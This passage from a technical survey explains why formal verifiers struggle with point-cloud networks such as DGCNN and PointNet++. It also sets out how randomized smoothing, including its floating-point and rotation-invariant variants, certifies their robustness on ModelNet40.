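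These tools now handle much more than ReLU networks. auto_LiRPA has optimised bounds for max pooling and for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and its examples include language classifiers built on transformers. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the splitting from ReLUs to other nonlinear operations and verifies small Vision Transformers, which apply attention to images. The verifier Marabou translates the network into logical and arithmetic constraints. Its 2019 version could give exact answers for any piecewise-linear network, including one with max pooling, and newer versions also accept some smooth functions.

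PointNet uses only weighted sums, ReLUs, max pooling and, in its T-Nets, products of the kind *3DVerifier* bounds between two planes. General-purpose verifiers have rules for all of these operations, and Lorenz and colleagues ran LiRPA on a PointNet without T-Nets. Exact verification is probably still infeasible. Xiao and colleagues count 97,000 neurons in a PointNet for 64 points. In their experiments, α,β-CROWN timed out on almost 99% of the images for a digit classifier with 56,592 neurons.

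As of late 2026, there appears to be no published verifier for DGCNN, PointNet++ or a point transformer. Users of auto_LiRPA have to write a bounding rule by hand for any operation it does not support. For these three architectures, it is difficult to find a rule that is both sound and tight enough to be useful.

### DGCNN: neighbours that change with the input

Even small shifts can give a point in DGCNN many possible sets of 20 nearest neighbours. Suppose 1,024 random points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and each may move by up to 0.01. A point's twentieth neighbour is typically about 0.28 away, and the shifts can change any distance by up to 0.02. Comparing the ranges of possible distances shows that about 15 points are certain to be among the 20 nearest and about 11 others could fill the remaining five places, which gives up to 462 possible sets.

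DGCNN takes a maximum over the neighbours, so a verifier can compute sound bounds without listing these sets. It can compute the upper bound from all 26 possible neighbours and the lower bound from the 15 certain ones. This might work in the first layer, but later layers measure distances between feature vectors, whose ranges are already wider, so fewer neighbours are certain and more are possible. After a few layers, the verifier would probably have to treat almost every point as a possible neighbour of every other, and the bounds would be too loose to certify anything.

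Neighbour selection also makes the network discontinuous. When two points tie for the last place among the nearest neighbours, an arbitrarily small shift can change which one is selected, even if their features are very different. The errors of linear relaxations for ReLUs, products and max pools shrink to zero as ε does, but near a tie the range of possible outputs may not shrink at all, and then no relaxation can give tight bounds. Branch and bound could split the input region according to which neighbour is closer, but 1,024 points have 523,776 pairwise distances, and each layer computes new ones.

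### PointNet++: farthest-point sampling

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides each PointNet++ layer into sampling, grouping and feature extraction. Feature extraction is done by a small PointNet, which existing rules can bound. Sampling and grouping choose points by position, so their results can change abruptly, as DGCNN's neighbour lists can.

Sampling is especially difficult because each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so one change can alter every later choice. Just ten steps with two possible choices each can produce 1,024 different samples. In the grouping step, a point near the edge of a centre's fixed radius can enter or leave the group.

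A verifier could avoid tracking the sampling sequence by treating every point as a possible centre. This would give sound upper bounds for a later max pool, but the lower bounds could rely only on centres that are certain to be chosen, which in the worst case means only the starting point. Fixing the sample chosen for the original cloud would make the calculation easy, but the certificate would then apply to a different network, because the real one samples again whenever the points move.

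### Point transformers: softmax attention

In an attention layer, the network computes a score $z_j$ for each point $j$ that a given point may attend to. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

$$w_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and the given point's new feature is the sum of the other points' features multiplied by these weights. The exponentials, the division and the products all have linear relaxations, as the work on Vision Transformers shows, so softmax alone does not rule out verification.

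The bounds can still become very loose when there are many points. If 1,024 equal scores can each rise or fall by 1, a single weight can grow to more than seven times its original value when its own score rises and all the others fall. The weights always add up to 1, but their separate upper limits add up to about 7.3. Linear relaxations can recover part of this loss by tracking how the weights depend on shared inputs, but they would have to track more than a million weights in every layer where each point attends to all the others.

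Many point transformers also select points. The Point Cloud Transformer uses both farthest-point sampling and nearest-neighbour search, according to *Representation Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* (2025), so it has the problems of PointNet++ and DGCNN as well as those of attention. Vision Transformers avoid the problems of point selection because they cut every image into the same fixed grid of patches. A point transformer in which every point attends to all the others, with no sampling, would be the easiest of these designs to verify.

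### A "verifier" that searches for counterexamples

Some programs that their developers call verifiers do not prove robustness. *PCV* (Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer, 2023) presents a "point cloud-based network verifier" for PointNet and describes how to build the set of reachable outputs layer by layer, which could produce certificates if done soundly. Instead of computing these sets, its two published algorithms shift every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, add random noise, clip the result to a fixed range and check whether the label has changed.

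Sarker and colleagues ran this test on 908 clouds from ten classes at seven values of ε and plotted PointNet's accuracy, which fell as ε grew. Every changed label is a counterexample, but the test does not prove robustness when the label stays the same. The curve is not a strict upper limit on robust accuracy at a given ε, because the noise added to the first step can push the total shift beyond ε.

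## Gaussian smoothing of PointNet and DGCNN

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's output labels, so it also works for DGCNN, which no published verifier covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a robustness radius one can guarantee by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. Schuchardt and colleagues applied this result to PointNet and DGCNN.

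### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier and $X$ a cloud of N points. The noise $E$ is an N×3 matrix whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of $X$:

$$g(X)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(X+E)=c\big).$$

Suppose that $f$ returns the label A on noisy copies of $X$ with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that

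$$g(X')=A\quad\text{for every } X' \text{ with } \lVert X-X'\rVert_F<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If 90% of the noisy copies get the label A, the radius is 1.28σ, and if 99% do, it is 2.33σ.

The theorem holds for any architecture, and $f$ can even be random, provided that its outputs do not depend on earlier calls. The formula also does not include the number of points. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger σ and thus a larger radius. Denser point clouds may have the same advantage, but Schuchardt and colleagues tested only clouds of 1,024 points.

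### Why a half-space is the worst case

To prove the theorem, fix a shift $\Delta$ of Frobenius norm $r$. We know that A has probability at least $p$ when the noise is centred at $X$, and we need to show that A still has probability above one half when the noise is centred at $X+\Delta$. Since we know nothing else about $f$, we consider the classifier that gives A the lowest probability at $X+\Delta$ among all those that give it probability at least $p$ at $X$.

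At any cloud $Z$, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\langle\Delta,\,Z-X\rangle}{\sigma^2}-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $Z$ lies from $X$ in the direction of $\Delta$. When the centre moves, the probability of A falls the most for a classifier that returns A where the ratio is lowest. The worst case is therefore a half-space, where the classifier returns A on one side of a plane perpendicular to $\Delta$ and a different label on the other. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

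Along the direction of $\Delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many points the cloud has. For A to have probability $p$, the plane must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $X$. Moving the centre towards the plane by $r$ reduces that distance by $r$, so the probability of A falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

This is above one half exactly when $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which proves the theorem.

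The base classifier could be exactly this half-space, so no larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone. Earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. A real network is rarely this unfavourable, and its smoothed version may be robust well beyond the certified radius. Proving that requires more information about $f$ than the share of votes for A.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

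1. Run $f$ on $n_0$ noisy copies of the cloud, and take the most frequent label as the candidate A.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new noisy copies, and count how many of them get the label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $\underline p$ that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, return A with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

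The second step needs new samples. The first step picks A because it received many votes, so counting those votes again would tend to overestimate A's probability.

For a chair of 1,024 points, let σ = 0.25, $n_0$ = 1,000, $n$ = 10,000 and α = 0.001. If "chair" wins the first vote and then gets 9,700 of the 10,000 new votes, the lower bound is 0.964. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.964)$ is about 1.80, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.80 = 0.45. The raw share of 0.97 would give 0.47, so accounting for the uncertainty of the estimate reduces the radius by only 0.02. With 5,100 votes for "chair", the lower bound would be about 0.495, and the algorithm would abstain.

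If an attacker moves only one point of this chair, the smoothed label stays the same for any shift of up to 0.45. If all 1,024 points move equally far, the limit is 0.45/√1,024, or about 0.014 per point. Under the worst-case formula, "chair" still gets at least 73% of the votes after a shift of total size 0.3.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, it moves each point by 0.40 on average, in a cloud that fits inside a sphere of radius 1. Its Frobenius norm is about 13.9, roughly 31 times the certified radius. The difference arises because the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, while an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in one.

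### Keeping permutation invariance

Like any norm certificate, the Frobenius radius also holds for the correspondence distance if $g$ is permutation-invariant. An invariant base classifier does not guarantee that $g$ is invariant, because the noise could depend on the row order.

Equal, independent noise on every point avoids the problem. For any permutation matrix $P$, the reordered noise $PE$ has the same distribution as $E$. Therefore

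$$\mathbb P\big(f(PX+E)=c\big)=\mathbb P\big(f(PX+PE)=c\big)=\mathbb P\big(f(P(X+E))=c\big)=\mathbb P\big(f(X+E)=c\big).$$

The second step factors out $P$, and the last step uses the invariance of $f$. Every label has the same probability for $PX$ as for $X$, so the majority vote is the same.

The equality fails if the first row gets less noise than the others. Reordering the cloud would then give the lower noise to a different point, which could change the winning label. A smoothing certificate with unequal noise might still be correct for row-by-row shifts, but it would not carry over to the correspondence distance.

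Schuchardt and colleagues prove a general version with two conditions. Adding noise to a transformed input must give the same distribution as transforming a noisy input, and the rule that combines the outputs must respect the symmetry. Majority voting over labels meets the second condition because reordering the points does not change the label. Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions also meets the first condition for rotations and translations, but PointNet and DGCNN are not invariant to rotation, so the ModelNet40 certificates use only invariance to reordering.

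Invariance applies to the exact probabilities. Two runs on a cloud will usually draw different noise and get slightly different counts, whether or not its points are in the same order. The certificate remains valid because it concerns $g$, which the counts only estimate.

### Results on ModelNet40

Schuchardt and colleagues used the standard clouds of 1,024 points, scaled into a sphere of radius 1. Their PointNet has one T-Net, which predicts a 3×3 matrix, and they put the same T-Net in front of DGCNN. They trained both networks with Gaussian noise of the same σ they later used for smoothing, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Each certificate used 1,000 samples to choose the label and 10,000 to bound its probability, with α = 0.001.

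| Noise σ | Average shift of a point | PointNet accuracy (%) | DGCNN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | above 80 | above 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 75.5 | 79.9 |

These are certified accuracies at radius zero, so abstentions count as errors. Smoothing at σ = 0.05 reduces accuracy only slightly. Without noise, PointNet with both of its T-Nets reached 89.2% in its original tests, and DGCNN reached 92.9%. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.25 allows larger certified radii but lowers PointNet's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and DGCNN's by 10.5.

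DGCNN's lead over PointNet grows with the smoothing noise. The two networks have almost the same certified accuracy at most radii when σ = 0.05, but DGCNN leads by up to 6.3 percentage points when σ = 0.25. Schuchardt and colleagues do not explain the lead. DGCNN combines each point with its neighbours, which may help it recover a noisy surface, but they also trained it for 400 epochs, twice as many as PointNet.

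Neighbour swaps, the main obstacle for a verifier, do not complicate randomized smoothing. The probability of a label under Gaussian noise changes smoothly as the points move, even where DGCNN's output on a single cloud changes abruptly. The theorem limits how fast that probability can fall, regardless of how the network classifies individual noisy copies.

Schuchardt and colleagues certify correspondence distances of up to 0.8 across all noise levels and report that the largest certifiable distance grows in proportion to σ. Both results follow from the number of samples, not from any specific property of PointNet or DGCNN.

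### The ceiling set by sampling

Suppose that all $n$ noisy copies get the same label. The true probability $p$ could still be slightly below 1, because a label with probability $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which this probability equals α, so $\underline p=\alpha^{1/n}$. No count can give a higher bound, and the largest radius that the algorithm can return is

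$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, $\underline p$ is 0.99931 and the ceiling is 3.20σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.80, the largest distance that Schuchardt and colleagues report. A classifier that gave every input the same label would be robust at any distance, but it would still get a radius of only 0.80. Comparisons of these radii with 3DVerifier's average of 0.959 should account for this ceiling.

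More samples raise the ceiling slowly:

| Samples | Highest lower bound on $p$ | Ceiling | At σ = 0.05 | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.22 | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the maximum certifiable radius by a little less than the one before. Doubling that maximum from 3.2σ to 6.4σ would take nearly 90 billion samples per cloud. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

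Raising the allowed error probability α from 0.001 to 0.01 helps even less, giving a ceiling of 3.31σ at 10,000 samples. Increasing σ raises the ceiling proportionally but also lowers accuracy.

The ceiling matters only for clouds with an almost unanimous vote. One dissenting vote in 10,000 lowers the radius from 0.80 to 0.78 at σ = 0.25. For the chair with 97% of the votes, unlimited sampling would raise the radius only from 0.45 to 0.47, because its radius depends mainly on how often noise changes the label.

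### What the guarantee covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a deployed system has the guarantee only if it also predicts by vote. Schuchardt and colleagues use 1,000 samples for each prediction.

The exact classifier $g$ always returns a label, but a vote over limited samples may be too close to determine the label. Cohen and colleagues therefore let their prediction algorithm abstain. On ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can choose a shift just inside the certified radius that leaves the correct label with only a small lead. The shift can't change the label of $g$, but it may make the algorithm abstain.

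With α = 0.001, unlucky sampling could produce up to about 2.5 false certificates on average over the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40. The actual number is probably lower, because overestimating $p$ produces a false certificate only if $g$ changes its label within the stated radius, and the radius assumes a worst case that real networks seldom match.

A smoothed classifier is accurate only if its base network can classify noisy clouds. The theorem also holds for a network trained only on clean data, but such a network may mislabel most noisy copies, making the vote wrong or inconclusive. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing tends to perform poorly for this reason. Schuchardt and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level, which took 21 minutes for a PointNet and 162 minutes for a DGCNN. Alternatively, a diffusion model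 can remove the noise before classification. The theorem then applies with the diffusion model and the classifier together as $f$.

### Rounding errors can make a certificate false

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can completely invalidate a certificate. Their counterexample is a classifier that takes a single number $x$ and returns 1 if $(x-a)+a$ equals $x$ and 0 otherwise, where $a=210/255\approx0.82$.

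In exact arithmetic the classifier would always return 1. On a computer, the subtraction and the addition each round their result, so the test often fails, but it almost always succeeds if $x$ came from adding noise to $a$. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, practically every noisy copy of $a$ gets the label 1, and the standard algorithm certifies a radius of 1.9. A simpler and looser bound gives 1.26. The point 0 is only 0.82 away from $a$, within both radii, but its smoothed label is 0 because only 46% of its noisy copies get the label 1.

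The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding can almost remove that overlap, because adding noise to one input can produce values that adding noise to the other cannot. The effect is slight for one coordinate but accumulates over many. For two CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most 2/255 in each coordinate, Voráček and Hein estimate a probability of only about 2 in 10 million that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other. Those images have 3,072 coordinates, as many as a cloud of 1,024 points.

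They also built an image classifier for which the standard algorithm certifies a radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a network needs only standard linear layers and ReLUs, so a dishonest developer could build one to obtain false certificates. Ordinary training does not seem to produce the problem. On the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the certified accuracies from standard and sound smoothing were within about one percentage point of each other.

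The repair restricts the noisy inputs to a grid. The program draws each grid value directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding noise and then rounding. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds if all images share the same noise samples, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard method. With new noise for every image, it takes 31.7 seconds. Sharing the noise means that errors on different images are no longer independent, but each certificate remains valid.

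Point clouds need one more step because their coordinates do not already lie on a grid. Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the input $X$ to the nearest grid point $X'$, certifying a radius $r$ there, and reporting $r-\lVert X-X'\rVert$ for $X$. With a grid spacing of 0.001, no coordinate moves by more than 0.0005, so the loss for 1,024 points is at most $0.0005\sqrt{3072}\approx0.028$. The paper gives 0.055 for this example, twice the correct value. The chair's radius would fall from 0.45 to about 0.42, and a grid ten times finer would reduce the loss to 0.003.

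Rounding every coordinate in the same way preserves permutation invariance, but not rotation invariance. Schuchardt and colleagues list no such rounding in their certification settings. Their certificates are therefore sound in exact arithmetic, but they do not rule out floating-point errors.

### Cost and ways to reduce it

With these settings, one certificate takes 11,000 forward passes. Certifying the test set took 81.7 minutes for PointNet on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, or about 2 seconds per cloud. DGCNN took 601.7 minutes, or 14.6 seconds per cloud, even though it ran on the much faster A100. Using 100,000 samples would raise the maximum certifiable radius to 3.81σ, but DGCNN would then need more than two minutes per cloud and nearly four days for the test set.

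Much of this work is unnecessary if we only need to know whether a cloud is robust at one fixed radius. At σ = 0.25, for instance, 123 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.4 with α = 0.001. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) therefore sample in stages and stop once the answer is clear, correcting for the repeated tests. Their method needed up to 55 times fewer samples on images.

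*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reduces the number of samples further with confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops. For a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it needed 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for the staged method. Both methods keep the usual guarantee for each input, and neither depends on the architecture, so they should work for point clouds without modification.

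Several methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling at the time of use. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean input. It measures on separate data how much this network overestimates the winning share, then subtracts a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. One forward pass replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy on images stays within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing. Because preparing the second network saves computation overall only after about 100,000 inputs, the method would be a poor choice for one pass over ModelNet40 but could suit a robot that classifies objects all day.

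The reduction in computation comes with a weaker guarantee. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each cloud, whereas Park and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, so certificates for one unusual kind of object could be wrong much more often. Their guarantee also does not apply to a cloud that an attacker has already altered, because that cloud no longer comes from the calibration distribution. The certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also limit errors only on average, but they need a single forward pass, which cuts the total for prediction and certification from 2,000 passes to 51.

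*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the network's class probabilities. It reports stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nearly a tenth of the computation and no training on noisy data. Skipping that training would especially help with DGCNN, which otherwise needs almost three hours of training for each noise level.

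Point-cloud research has been slower to change. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) still uses the 2019 method as its smoothing baseline, with σ = 0.5. This is twice the highest noise level that Schuchardt and colleagues tested, and PointNet's accuracy fell to 75.5% at that lower level (σ = 0.25).

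## Smoothing that uses rotation and translation invariance

Gaussian smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, even when its designer knows that certain changes to the input never affect the output. Schuchardt and Günnemann use this knowledge to enlarge the certified region of a classifier that is invariant to rotation, translation or both. They call the result a gray-box certificate because it combines the usual vote count with the known invariance.

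If smoothing does not use rotation invariance, even a slight turn puts the object outside the certified radius. ModelNet40 test clouds have an average Frobenius norm of 19.17, so turning one by 2° about a random axis typically changes it by about 0.55 in the same norm. At σ = 0.1, 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.32.

### The orbit-based certificate

The orbit of a cloud is the set of all clouds that the chosen symmetries can turn it into. Suppose that smoothing guarantees the label of every cloud within Frobenius distance $r$ of $X$. If the base classifier is invariant to rotation and translation, the smoothed classifier is too, so the guarantee extends to the orbit of every cloud in the ball. The enlarged region contains every rotated or shifted copy of the ball:

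$$\Big\{X' :\ \min_{R,t}\lVert X'R^{\top}+\mathbf 1t^{\top}-X\rVert_F<r\Big\}.$$

If the classifier also ignores the order of the points, the region becomes a ball in the registration distance.

This minimum is needed only to check whether a particular cloud $X'$ lies in the region. If the points are already matched, one centres both clouds and finds the best rotation from the singular value decomposition of a 3×3 matrix. If the matching is also unknown, no efficient exact method is available, but an approximate search is still sound, because any alignment that brings $X'$ within $r$ of $X$ proves that $X'$ is in the region. Failing to find such an alignment does not prove that $X'$ is outside it.

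### The worst case among invariant classifiers

The orbit-based certificate uses the radius from the ordinary smoothing theorem, whose worst case is a classifier that splits the input space along a plane. A rotation-invariant network usually cannot be that classifier, because rotating a cloud can move it across the plane.

The tight certificate excludes such impossible cases. It considers only invariant classifiers that give label A to noisy copies of $X$ with probability at least $p$, and finds the lowest probability that any of them gives A at $X'$. If that probability is above one half, the label is certified at $X'$. Because the minimum is taken over fewer classifiers than it would be without invariance, it cannot be lower, so the certified region cannot be smaller. No method that uses only $p$ and the invariance can certify more.

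To find the minimum, Schuchardt and Günnemann pick one representative from each orbit. An invariant classifier gives every point cloud in an orbit the same label, so its labels for the representatives determine its labels for all other clouds. The problem is then the same as in ordinary smoothing, except that the distribution of the representatives replaces that of the noisy clouds, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves it.

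### Translation: remove the mean displacement

Let $\Delta=X'-X$ contain the displacements of the points, and let $\bar\Delta$ be their mean. Gaussian noise on a cloud has two independent parts: a shift of the cloud's centre, and the movement of the points relative to that centre. The first part cannot affect a translation-invariant classifier. The second is still Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of the $3N-3$ remaining directions, so the ordinary argument applies to it. The lowest possible probability of A at $X'$ is

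$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac1\sigma\lVert\Delta-\mathbf 1\bar\Delta\rVert_F\Big),$$

and the label is safe whenever $\lVert\Delta-\mathbf 1\bar\Delta\rVert_F<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The orbit-based certificate gives the same condition, because undoing the mean displacement brings $X'$ as close to $X$ as a shift can. The simple method is therefore already tight for translation. The worst-case plane is perpendicular to the centred displacement, and shifting a whole cloud never carries it across such a plane.

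The table compares three attacks on the chair with 1,024 points and a certified radius of 0.45, assuming that the base classifier is translation-invariant. Each attack moves some of the points a distance $d$ in the same direction.

| Points that move | Size of Δ | Size without the mean | Largest safe $d$, ordinary | Largest safe $d$, translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 32$d$ | 0 | 0.014 | unlimited |
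| 512 | 22.6$d$ | 16$d$ | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 1 | $d$ | 0.9995$d$ | 0.4500 | 0.4502 |

In the second row, the mean displacement is $d/2$. Removing it leaves half the points displaced by $d/2$ forwards and the other half by $d/2$ backwards, which raises the limit by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Invariance hardly helps against an attack on a single point, because such an attack barely moves the centre.

Schuchardt and Günnemann correctly note that the new region has infinitely more volume than the old one. But we can infer little from this about most attacks, because the region is unlimited in only three of its 3,072 dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a similar gain on images, where projecting each image onto a low-dimensional subspace and smoothing there increases the certified volume by orders of magnitude. Centring a cloud is also a projection,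 but it discards only three dimensions.

### Rotation: averaging over all turns

For rotation, the tight certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one, unless $X'$ is an exact rotated copy of $X$. The worst-case invariant classifier returns A for a noisy cloud $Z$ when

$$\frac{\beta_{X'}(Z)}{\beta_X(Z)}\le\kappa,\qquad \beta_X(Z)=\int\exp\!\Big(\frac{\langle ZR^{\top},X\rangle}{\sigma^2}\Big)\,dR ,$$

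where the integral runs over all rotations $R$. The value $\beta_X(Z)$ is large if some rotation makes $Z$ resemble $X$. The threshold κ is set so that A has probability $p$ at $X$.

How much the tight certificate improves on the orbit-based one depends on the cloud's size relative to the noise. Schuchardt and Günnemann give a two-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, $p$ = 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, which an attacker enlarges without rotating. The orbit-based certificate covers changes of up to about 0.42, and the tight one covers changes of up to 0.73.

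This cloud is practically a single point at the origin, so the example reduces to a two-dimensional problem. If a half-plane contains 80% of the noise, its boundary is 0.84σ from the centre of the noise, and moving the centre to the boundary reduces that share to one half. The decision region of a rotation-invariant classifier cannot be a half-plane, and the worst case is instead a disc. The disc needs a radius of 1.79σ to contain 80% of the noise, and the centre has to move by 1.46σ, or 0.73, before that share falls to one half.

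But a change of 0.73 enlarges this tiny cloud about 74-fold, which is hardly a realistic attack. If the cloud is much larger than the noise, its orientation remains clear in every noisy copy. The rotations near the best alignment then dominate each integral, and the worst case is again close to a half-space. Here the tight certificate improves on ordinary smoothing only for changes close to rotations, which the orbit-based certificate also handles.

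No closed formula gives κ or the final probability, so Schuchardt and Günnemann estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on noisy copies of $X$, and compute a lower bound on $p$ from the votes.
2. Draw new noise around $X$, compute the ratio of the two integrals for each sample, and use the ratios to find a lower bound on κ.
3. Draw noise around $X'$, count how often the ratio is at most this bound, and compute a lower confidence bound on that probability. If it is above one half, the label is certified at $X'$.

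Only the first step runs the network. The ratio depends on a few inner products, so the other steps only need samples from a 4-dimensional normal distribution for 2D clouds or a 16-dimensional one for 3D clouds, however many points there are. A certificate takes about 0.05 seconds in 2D and 6.3 seconds in 3D, where it takes longer because the integral over rotations must be computed numerically. The tight certificate also has no single radius, because it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

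The three bounds use error levels of α, α/2 and α/3, which the paper describes as a Holm–Bonferroni correction that keeps the total error below α. These levels add up to about 1.8α, so with α = 0.001 a union bound limits the chance of a false certificate only to about 0.18%. Using α/3 for every bound would restore the claimed 0.1% limit and loosen the bounds only slightly.

### Making PointNet and DGCNN invariant

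Neither PointNet nor DGCNN is rotation-invariant, so Schuchardt and Günnemann add a preprocessing step that brings every cloud into a standard position. They centre the cloud and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the points vary most and least. All rotated copies of a cloud have the same coordinates along these axes, except that each of the three axes can point either way, which gives eight possible poses. If two axes have nearly equal variance, their order is uncertain as well, and the program considers all 48 combinations of order and direction.

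EnsPointNet runs PointNet on all 8 or 48 poses and averages the class scores, so its output does not depend on which pose the analysis returns. EnsDGCNN does the same with DGCNN. AttnPointNet leaves out the mirror-image poses and combines the rest with a self-attention layer. The two averaging models include the mirror images, which makes them invariant to reflection too, so their certified regions could also contain mirrored copies of the ball.

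If two variances are exactly equal, as they can be for a square table, their axes can point anywhere in a plane, and 48 poses are not enough. Smoothing avoids this problem because noisy copies have exactly equal variances with probability zero.

Sampling remains feasible with the extra poses. On an A100 GPU, 11,000 noisy copies of a ModelNet40 cloud take 1.6 seconds with EnsPointNet, 1.4 seconds with AttnPointNet and 24.9 seconds with EnsDGCNN.

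### Results on ModelNet40 and MNIST

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested the certificates on ModelNet40 and on two-dimensional clouds made from the bright pixels of MNIST digits. They merged the classes 6 and 9, which look alike when one is rotated by 180°. They trained each network on clouds with the same noise level that smoothing later used. They tested noise levels up to σ = 0.25, and the smoothed models kept at least 50% accuracy throughout this range.

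The main experiment added a random perturbation of size 0.1 to each test cloud, rotated it by an angle θ, and checked whether each method could certify the original label. It used σ = 0.1 and ten repetitions per cloud and angle. The certified share fell almost to zero at θ = 2° under ordinary smoothing, but stayed nearly constant as θ increased with the invariance-aware certificates. Further tests on ModelNet40, with all three models and angles up to 90°, gave the same result.

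In the main experiment, the tight rotation certificate guaranteed no perturbed cloud that the orbit-based one missed. This fits the theory, since the average norm is at least 77 times σ on ModelNet40 and at least 43 times σ on MNIST. The random perturbations sample only some directions, but the two-dimensional calculations covered a grid of directions and showed the same pattern for clouds only ten times as large as σ. For current datasets, there is little reason to use the tight version, which takes 6.3 seconds per perturbed cloud.

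Translation invariance did help in a test on MNIST that enlarged the digits without rotating them. At σ = 0.2, certificates that used only rotation invariance covered changes of up to about 0.62, close to the sampling ceiling of 0.64. Adding translation invariance extended this to 0.8 for some digits. Scaling a cloud about the origin moves its centre only if the centre is not at the origin, so some of the digit clouds must have been off-centre.

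### The cost of invariance under noise

Built-in rotation invariance can make a base classifier less accurate on noisy clouds. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) compared ten architectures on a ten-class subset of ModelNet40. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05, the rotation-invariant network RIConv++ was 30.3% accurate, compared with 71.7% for PointNet and 84.7% for DGCNN. Aligning clouds by principal component analysis at test time also reduced accuracy on noisy clouds.

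Training removed most of the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues added rotated, noisy and partly hidden clouds to the training and penalised changes in the network's features. Under the same noise, RIConv++ then reached 83.0% accuracy, PointNet 84.0% and DGCNN 81.3%. Another invariant network, RISurConv, reached only 43.3% because its training became unstable. These accuracies are measured, not certified, but they suggest that an invariant base classifier depends heavily on training with noise.

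### One known property instead of every layer

None of these certificates required a bound on any layer, so they apply to EnsDGCNN as readily as to EnsPointNet, although DGCNN's changing neighbour lists have so far prevented verifiers from handling it. The user only has to establish that the output never changes under the symmetry, and the centring and alignment steps ensure this for any network that follows them.

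In practice, using invariance increases the certified radius only for changes that rotate or translate the point cloud. If an attacker bends a chair leg without turning or shifting the chair, invariance adds almost nothing to the radius.

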